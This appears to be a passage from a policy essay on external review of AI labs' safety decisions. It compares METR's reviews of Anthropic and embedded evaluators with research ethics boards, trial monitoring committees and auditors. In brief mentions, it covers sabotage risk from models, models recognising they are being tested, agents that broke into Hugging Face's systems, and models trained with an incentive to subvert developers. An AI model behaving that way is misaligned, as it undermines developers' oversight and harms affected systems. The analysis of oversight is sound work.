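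One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device, a claim it could have disproved by searching the FDA's public database. The other two boards asked for so much information, including the results of the supposed animal tests, that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

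Kutz, who presented the results to Congress, also described a fake review board the investigators had set up and advertised with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans for a study involving invasive surgery. Because the study was privately funded and used no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have authorised work at a new site without registering with anyone.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that had approved the device as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast blamed the approval on its trust in its members' professional credentials. It stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

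The test shows why it matters who chooses the reviewer. If each board had a one-in-three chance of approving a bad study, and the chances were independent, a company that could try three boards in turn would get the study approved about 70% of the time. The FDA considered requiring companies to tell a board about earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006. A lab that hires its own outside reviewer should at least have to disclose any reviewer who has already turned the model down.

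By 2021, independent boards were reviewing 48% of the drug research in FDA data, up from 25% in 2012, though the pandemic's disruption of university research may have exaggerated the rise. GAO's 2023 report found that two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the research that independent boards reviewed. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed might make such boards pay less attention to harm, but one praised their well-trained staff. Two independent boards reported taking about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few to tell whether the faster ones were careless.

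Government inspectors could look into this, but they visit few boards. The country has about 2,300 boards. The health department's research protection office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half the clinical research it regulated but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years.

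GAO also found that neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because nobody had a validated way to measure it. GAO suggested options such as mock studies, which would repeat the 2009 test routinely. The agencies held meetings about these options but had adopted none when GAO closed the recommendation. AI labs could do better from the start by occasionally giving their reviewers a safety case with a planted flaw and publishing how often the reviewers find it.

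### Do the boards cost more than they protect?

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the United States should abolish review boards. His book *The Censor's Hand* (2015) argues that most research is no riskier than things people do every day without asking the government, yet boards can delay or reshape almost any study, with no clear rules and hardly any duty to explain themselves.

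In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Schneider blamed the boards' incentives. Boards that approve a study risk lawsuits and federal penalties if something goes wrong. If they refuse, "little harm can come to them", because researchers can't risk offending people with so much power over their work. Schneider cited reports that dealing with review boards can use up 15% of a multi-site study's budget. Chris Blattman, who studies poverty and violence, hesitated to post Schneider's criticisms on a blog for fear of offending the authorities, and suggested that this hesitation might be evidence for Schneider's argument. But Blattman thought Schneider went much too far in denying that there was good evidence that boards improve research or protect anyone.

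Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 people a year. If its study takes 18 weeks to get approval instead of three, and nothing else is holding the study up, the extra 15 weeks lead to nearly 290 deaths. Most experimental treatments don't work, though, and studies usually face other delays.

The size of the delay is still in dispute. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, cites a project that cut review from 63 days to 18.8, which is good evidence that boards can be needlessly slow. Pearce also cites a stroke trial whose sites took a median of 784 days to open after the first submission to a regulator, but that figure covers far more than ethics review. Min-Fu Tsan, whose defence of the boards Pearce was answering, argued that a newer requirement for many studies to use a single board had dealt with the delays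 from multiple reviews. Pearce replied with studies in which the burden had shifted or even grown. Another critique, *Science Is the Thing* (2025), calls the present system "Hyper-Protectionism".

Schneider would rather punish researchers who do wrong, as the law punishes doctors and journalists. This may well be enough for a survey about voting habits, but it is much less convincing for research that could kill people, since a penalty doesn't undo the harm. For an AI release, it might also be impossible to prove which model helped an attacker, and the damages could exceed what the lab could pay.

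The lawyer and ethicist George Annas accepts many of Schneider's complaints but prefers reform. In *Research Censorship on Campus*, he proposes an independent federal agency that would hear appeals from local boards and publish written opinions, so that boards could learn from each other's cases. Members of the public would make up most of each board, and its meetings would be open. AI reviewers could easily adopt the practice of publishing opinions, but open meetings would be harder because discussing why a model's safeguards might fail could help people defeat them.

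The incentives Schneider describes give university boards reason to be too cautious, but lab executives lose revenue for every month they hold back a finished model. A board that worried mainly about being blamed for a disaster would counter that pressure to release. It could also be too cautious and deprive hospitals of defensive tools, so it should have to publish its reasons for refusals as well as approvals.

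### Data monitoring committees

A review board decides whether to approve a trial before anyone knows how it will turn out. Once the trial is running, the patients' doctors and the company usually don't know who is getting the new drug, but a data monitoring committee does. This small group, typically doctors and statisticians who are independent of the company and the researchers, compares the results of patients who are getting the drug with those of patients who aren't at intervals during the trial. It keeps the results confidential because doctors might stop enrolling patients if they heard that one treatment was ahead.

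Before it sees any results, the committee also needs written rules for when to stop the trial. Statisticians often call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. But if the committee applies this test seven times as results accumulate, a useless drug has roughly a one-in-six chance of passing at least once.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, an American study of 3,837 people, avoided this problem with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which requires much stronger evidence early on than later. The trial tested whether propranolol, a drug that slows the heart, improved survival after a heart attack. The committee measured the difference in deaths as a z-score, the number of standard errors by which it differed from zero. With seven planned looks at the data, the z-score boundary at look *k* was 2.063 × √(7/*k*). *Statistical Aspects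 of Early Termination in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (DeMets, Hardy and colleagues, 1984) describes the decision to stop the trial early.

| Look | Stop if the z-score reaches | Observed z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.46 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 2.73 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 2.82 |
| 7 | 2.06 | (trial already stopped) |

The result in favor of propranolol had already passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, a z-score of 1.96, at the committee's second look at the data. The committee waited until the result crossed its stricter boundary at the sixth look, in October 1981, and the trial ended nine months early. About 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on the placebo.

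Waiting protected future patients from a false result, but some people on the placebo may have died because of the delay. Committees therefore often demand less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In 1989, researchers in another American heart trial stopped giving patients two widely prescribed drugs for suppressing irregular heartbeats, because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the difference, since heart patients often die anyway.

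Monitoring committees usually only advise the trial's sponsor, which makes the decision, but their advice can be hard to ignore. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its covid vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and federal officials that it was concerned about outdated data, and the officials made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca soon published a new figure of 76%.

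### A stopping rule for a deployed model

A lab could write a similar rule for Heron 2, the invented model from the decision log. Suppose the lab released it after forecasting that it would substantially help with two confirmed break-ins a month. An independent committee would check the running total each month. If the total reached the limit, the lab would suspend long unsupervised tasks until it had explained the excess to the committee's satisfaction.

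| Months since release | Break-ins expected | Suspend if the total reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 |

If break-ins happen independently and the forecast is right, the lab has less than a 3% chance of a false alarm over the three months. If the true rate is three times the forecast, the rule has about a 92% chance of catching it, compared with about a 50% chance if the rate is double. The lab could lower the limits to catch more of these cases, but it would then suspend a safe model more often.

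The rule only works if somebody finds the break-ins. When Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for its contractors for eleven months, the logging was off too, so a committee counting alerts would have been reassured to see none. A serious gap in monitoring should therefore also be a reason to suspend access. The committee should also be able to count cases that the lab didn't find. This would give outsiders a practical way to challenge a release. A hospital could report a confirmed attack, which would bring the total closer to the limit, without having to argue about the lab's whole safety case.

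The lab also lacks a placebo group. In a trial, the comparison shows how many people would have died without the drug, but here the expected number of break-ins is only the lab's forecast. Attackers might have managed some of the break-ins with another tool, and the number of break-ins will grow if more people use the model. The lab could release the model to some accounts before others and compare the two groups, though criminals may move to accounts that have it. The committee should at least approve the forecast, and any adjustment for growth, before the release.

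The committee can't wait to count harms that must not happen even once, such as a pandemic. It would have to watch for warning signs instead, and one might be enough to act on. For example, if an outside tester got past the biology safeguards and obtained usable instructions, the lab could suspend the affected capability the same day.

The lab could publish the limits in advance and show the committee the account logs in confidence. Outsiders would then know what should happen and when, even though they couldn't see the evidence.

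### Reviewing harm to society

Under the Common Rule, review boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. This is a major gap for AI, because a board can consider risks to a programmer testing a new model, such as eye strain, but not whether the finished model will help criminals.

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants had to write a statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from different fields read the statements and asked some applicants for changes. Nobody received the money until they had completed the process.

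The panel reviewed 41 proposals and eventually supported all of them. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, so the true share who felt this influence could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The survey covered researchers' opinions of the review and did not measure whether the projects did less harm.

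Stanford's panel had influence because researchers needed the grants. AI labs mostly fund themselves, but their research teams compete for computing power. A lab could withhold it from a large training run until the team had answered the reviewers' questions. This would bring outsiders in before the lab had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it then wanted to sell.

Two proposals from 2026 would move labs partway toward this. OpenAI wants labs to produce safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run, a step that resembles the continuing review of a study. Anthropic suggests that third parties judge developers' safety arguments, which is closer to a review board's power to approve. For a third party's refusal to have the same force as a review board's, it would have to bind the lab's chief executive, and the lab would have to be barred from taking the same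 model to a more lenient reviewer.

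## Outside reviewers with access to confidential evidence

The outside organisations that review AI labs' safety decisions can't stop a lab's work the way a university's review board can stop a study, but they sometimes see evidence that the public doesn't. The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reasoning several times since October 2025. Its reviews show what an external reviewer can find out and how much of it the lab lets the public read.

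### Anthropic's rules for external review

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires a full external review only if a risk report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research. Its public version must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition. In other cases, unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic promises only to "work toward" regular external review. It calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

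Reviewers must know how to test models for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so Anthropic shouldn't choose a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also must not be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone at the company. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve its choice.

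Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. But the board and the Trust receive a report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, so a required review can start after the decision it examines. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may require this later. A late review is still of some use because the company can change its safeguards on a model that is already running.

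Reviewers see nearly everything, since Anthropic can remove material from their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because it is sensitive. But Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, and then perhaps nobody outside the company reads the whole argument.

The review has to address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and what would reduce the risks further. The reviewer must also judge the redactions, which includes stating whether anything missing from the public version matters to their disagreements with the report. That statement is probably the most useful part for other readers, since they can't judge the importance of a passage they have never seen.

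Reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except for confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. But section 3.6 doesn't require Anthropic to reply to reviewers, or to change anything if they disagree with it. Anthropic also promises to have a third party check, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this check won't cover whether its decisions were right.

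### METR's reviews up to May 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare the public version with the full text. METR welcomed the exercise but warned that its methods would not have been reliable if a developer had tried to game the review.

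In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the version dated February 11 and another of a revised version that Anthropic sent on March 3. It also promised a further review if changes in the updated public version affected its opinion. This is a sensible precaution, because a lab could otherwise get a favourable review of one document and publish a different one.

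METR's most critical review, published on May 8, examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that only 16 people took part. METR also objected to the survey's wording and coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had shown that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no", which changed 6% of the sample.

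The more important objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which focused on whether a model could fully automate research. AI might speed up research a great deal before it reached that point, and the speed-up could be dangerous too.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of public reports would have been much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court would have sent an agency's decision back for better reasons, whatever later evidence showed. METR had no such power, but it expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review of the changes it expected.

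### Who controls the reviewer's text

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's rights over METR's text varied between reviews. The table compares the terms of three reviews: METR's early assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 (terms disclosed in METR 2026), the misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Published | Subject | METR's main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
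|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests over ten business days | Review and edit |
| October 20 | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The company's internal version of the report | Redact any part or veto publication |
| November 5 | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information |

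Anthropic did not use its veto in October. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, though METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Even an unused veto makes a mild review harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have softened it in advance. METR at least disclosed the terms, so readers could take them into account. Section 3.6 wouldn't allow such a veto over a compulsory review.

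This work can also be slow. The two reviews of the August risk report came out 67 and 83 days after it, and by the second, nearly four months had passed since the report's July 15 coverage date. The 30-day target didn't necessarily apply to either review, and spending eleven weeks inside a company takes longer than reading one document. But a review that comes out after the next model's release can't help anyone decide whether to release that model.

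### The November 2026 assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team for the November work at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which labs sell the use of their models), which METR used mostly to analyse data. The team saw figures on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

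METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

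These numbers mattered because a doubling of progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if automation plausibly caused much of it. They came out alongside METR's review of the August risk report. In that review, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Access to the private version of the report made a clear difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more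 informative than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but someone who read only the public report might have thought that the company was comfortably below its threshold.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the organisation had. Cotra's reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy was that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

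METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's explanation was that it had taken out confidential details that might help rival developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz particularly regrets the missing analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check that finding.

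Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. If the danger is that AI development is going too fast, publishing information that helps others go faster would add to it. But the same reason applies to nearly all good evidence about the speed of research, so outsiders will probably see the least evidence on the question where they most need to check the company's judgment. Checking is also harder because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to weigh it. A second reviewer could examine the same material and publish whether it agreed with METR, which would give the public another opinion without giving rivals any more data.

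On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The dates alone don't show that METR's work prompted the declaration.

The declaration could make the next external review compulsory, but Section 3.6 applies to models that have crossed the threshold, and the declaration was about the company's pace and future models. So the Responsible Scaling Officer will presumably have to decide which model is the first to count as highly capable. Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. Before then, outsiders could usefully ask the company whether it considers any model in the report highly capable.

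### Evaluators inside the labs

METR's November assessment was an early example of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a lab with access much like an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to the practice and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Apollo, which also evaluates AI models for labs, points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before release. The risks also depend on the controls around the model, such as whether anyone monitors all its uses. And models may recognise that they are being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during OpenAI's internal work, so an evaluator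 who tested only the final version would have started after the break-in.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access to confidential evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received workspace and company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to be accountable for decisions when the company can't publish all the evidence. METR will publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

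Accenture is a less obvious choice than METR as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, and it can hire far more people than a nonprofit can. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose business if it reported that leading models were too dangerous to use. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

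More access also means more places from which secrets can leak. In an August 2026 notice in its *Updates*, METR described two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A lab can reasonably require evaluators to work on the lab's equipment, as Anthropic does, but it shouldn't use security as a reason to deny them access entirely.

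Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions. Apollo suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This would partly address Cotra's objection that companies' public claims are too general to check, provided the evaluators can insist on precise ones.

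### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Apollo soon got a chance to try its method at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. They will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.

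OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. If an engineer mentions that a safety test was rushed, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the findings. Engineers may speak more freely under this rule, but it will presumably cover much of what embedded evaluators learn.

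METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI chose the run, and METR will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

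Mowshowitz thinks highly of all four assessors and is glad the programme exists, but he argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI instead gives each assessor only the access OpenAI thinks the assessment needs. This limits the harm if an assessor leaks something, but an evaluator who can see only what is relevant to an agreed question will have trouble finding a problem nobody thought to ask about.

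Google took part in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that the four companies used internally. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. So a reviewer can sometimes publish most of what matters, at least when the subject is the behaviour of agents and not the speed of a lab's research. METR also lists Google DeepMind among the companies that have given it access and tokens. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo and other firms.

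### Can METR check Anthropic?

Some critics think embedding METR at Anthropic will achieve very little. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers the title's question with a flat "No".

Gyges's most serious objection is that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The two organisations also have financial ties. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts tokens, which have a market price. Some of its recent funding came from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

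Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Finally, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, so Gyges considers Amodei's comparison with banking seriously misleading.

METR's record is the best answer to the first objection, though not a conclusive one. It published a finding that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and later told the public how much of the key evidence the company had removed. A reviewer that only wanted to please its friends would probably not have done either, but readers can't see the criticisms METR chose not to make. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers with close personal relationships at the company, but count only family, romantic partners and people who live together, so an old friend could still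 review the company's work.

METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million from donors in six months. That should make it less dependent on any one lab's goodwill and let it hire more people, though the question of where its donors' money came from remains.

Six people can't watch everything that thousands of employees do, so METR is too small to supervise Anthropic, but it can check particular claims. A team of about half that size estimated the pace of Anthropic's research and noticed that the public report had described it less candidly than the private one.

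It is harder to justify letting a lab revoke a reviewer's access. Expelling METR after a critical review would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But a lab could instead answer requests more slowly or choose a friendlier evaluator next time, and few outsiders would notice. Government evaluators can lose access too. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has lost access and later regained it. An evaluator that needs a lab's permission can't promise the public that it will review the next release.

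After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its bank supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report found that they had deferred too much to the banks. The supervisors were public employees with legal powers, so giving METR the same powers would not by itself guarantee its independence.

### How much assurance a review gives

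The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four levels of assurance to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. That confidence depends on how much the auditors could see, how long they had and how hard it would have been to deceive them.

At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and still rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is close to the better outside assessments available when the paper came out. At the second level, auditors get deeper access and examine the organisation as well as its models. At the fourth and highest level, verification is continuous and can withstand deliberate deception by the company, so rival countries could rely on it in a treaty. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

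METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so METR could check the company's reasoning but not its facts. That review would barely reach the first level. METR's November assessment used internal data and interviews, and was closer to the second. Either might have missed deception by a company determined to mislead METR.

The levels don't measure safety. A thorough audit could establish with little doubt that a lab's model is dangerous, and a superficial one could find nothing wrong with it. A lab that advertises a high level of assurance should therefore also publish the auditors' conclusions. A level would still help someone challenge a release, because they could see whether the reviewer had checked the disputed fact or simply accepted it from the company.

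### The Gujarat trial

Few experiments have tested whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. The best evidence comes from a two-year trial with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. State rules required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

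The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued as before. In the other, the regulator's scheme assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff later repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

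Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

On these figures, a clean report was very weak evidence that a plant was within the limit. Out of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report and seven were reported as over the limit. Even if all seven really were over, another 52 were too, so a plant with a clean report had a 56% chance (52 ÷ 93) of breaking the rule. Someone who ignored the audit would have put the chance at 59%, the share of all plants that were over the limit.

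Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, and the plants polluted as before, the number of violators with clean reports would fall from 52 to about ten in every 100 plants. About 20% of the plants with clean reports would then be breaking the rule, a smaller share than before. In fact the plants also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Accurate reports had consequences because the regulator could punish or even close a plant. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as policy.

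The trial tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show which of them had the most effect. This matters for AI labs because METR has already given up cash payment, but the lab still chooses its reviewer and can decline to invite it back. If the auditors in Gujarat were corrupted because the companies they audited chose them, unpaid reviewers may face some of the same pressure.

Labs could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign reviewers by lot and pay them a fixed amount. A second team could repeat part of each review without knowing the first team's answer. The main obstacle is that very few organisations can do this work. A lottery among three or four of them would still stop a lab from choosing the most agreeable one, but each would soon know every lab well, and some would have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

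Repeat checks would also be less conclusive than they were in Gujarat, where a second inspector could put an instrument in the same chimney. No instrument can measure whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research. If two careful teams disagreed, the cause would probably be ambiguous evidence rather than dishonesty, but the public would still benefit from knowing that the evidence was ambiguous.

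### Who can start a review

An outsider with good evidence usually can't start any of these reviews. Anthropic can arrange one whenever it wants, and the Trust can request one. At least 200 Anthropic staff see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. OpenAI decides whom to invite and agrees on the subject with them.

If the model in the earlier example belonged to Anthropic, the hospitals would face another problem, because the company's risk reports concentrate on misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the reports don't include cyberattacks among the main threats. A reviewer could therefore examine an entire risk report without considering whether criminals can split an attack across dozens of accounts.

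Embedded evaluators could help, because with an employee's access they might be able to search the account logs for divided attacks without making the logs public. The hospitals could already write to METR, but METR wouldn't have to look into their evidence, and its agreement with the lab might not cover the subject. A lab could solve this by letting its evaluators accept evidence from anyone and decide for themselves what to pursue. The evaluators could then publish how many submissions they received, how many they investigated and how often the lab changed something.

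The evaluators would need more staff to assess these submissions. If each took a day, 100 of them would take 20 working weeks, compared with about 27 for METR's entire November assessment. A common fund could pay for people to sort the submissions, so that the evaluators still had time for their own investigations. The evaluators might send the hospitals only a few sentences in reply, since the details could help attackers, but they should at least tell them whether they checked the logs and whether the lab changed anything as a result.

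## Challenging decisions that are secret or urgent

If an evaluator tells the hospitals only that it checked the logs, they can't know whether it looked for the right pattern. A lab can reasonably say that the evidence might help attackers and that the decision may be too urgent to debate first. Courts and governments have dealt with both problems for decades and found partial answers.

### Special advocates

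Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist living in Britain, spent six years in detention while the government tried to deport him to India as a threat to national security. He couldn't appeal to a court on the merits. An advisory panel heard his case, but he had no right to a lawyer there, received only an outline of the allegations and never learned what it advised. The Home Secretary could ignore the panel's advice.

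In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the UK's review procedure gave Chahal too little protection. The court accepted that a government may have to hide its intelligence sources, but it pointed to Canada, where a security-cleared lawyer could question witnesses in place of a person excluded from the hearing.

The next year, Britain set up the Special Immigration Appeals Commission with a similar arrangement. Its special advocates are security-cleared barristers who see evidence the appellant is not allowed to see. An advocate first reads the open material and can discuss it with the appellant. Once the government hands over the secret material, the advocate generally needs the tribunal's permission to communicate with the appellant about the case. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues for more disclosure and challenges the evidence that stays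 secret.

The ban on communication seriously handicaps the advocate. If a secret report places the appellant at a meeting in Leeds on a certain day, the advocate can't ask whether the appellant was somewhere else, such as in hospital. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that an advocate can't be useful unless the person knows enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. The House of Lords applied this to terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted where they could go and whom they could meet. The government could still protect its sources, but it had to disclose the gist of the allegations or stop relying on them.

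In 2011, when ministers proposed extending closed hearings to ordinary civil claims, 57 of the advocates signed a response calling the procedure "inherently unfair". They complained that the government often disclosed material late and that they had no practical way to call their own witnesses or experts. They also rarely asked for permission to communicate with the people they represented, partly because the government would see what they wanted to ask and might learn their strategy from it. Parliament still extended the hearings in 2013.

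Advocates sometimes find things that nobody else could. In 2006, an advocate who happened to be acting in two deportation cases noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of the same false passport. Neither appellant could have noticed this, because neither saw the other's file.

### The surveillance court's outside lawyers

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance, and until 2015 its judges usually heard only from the government. After Edward Snowden's leaks, Congress required the court to keep a panel of at least five outside advisers, mostly lawyers with security clearances. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge decides that an appointment isn't appropriate.

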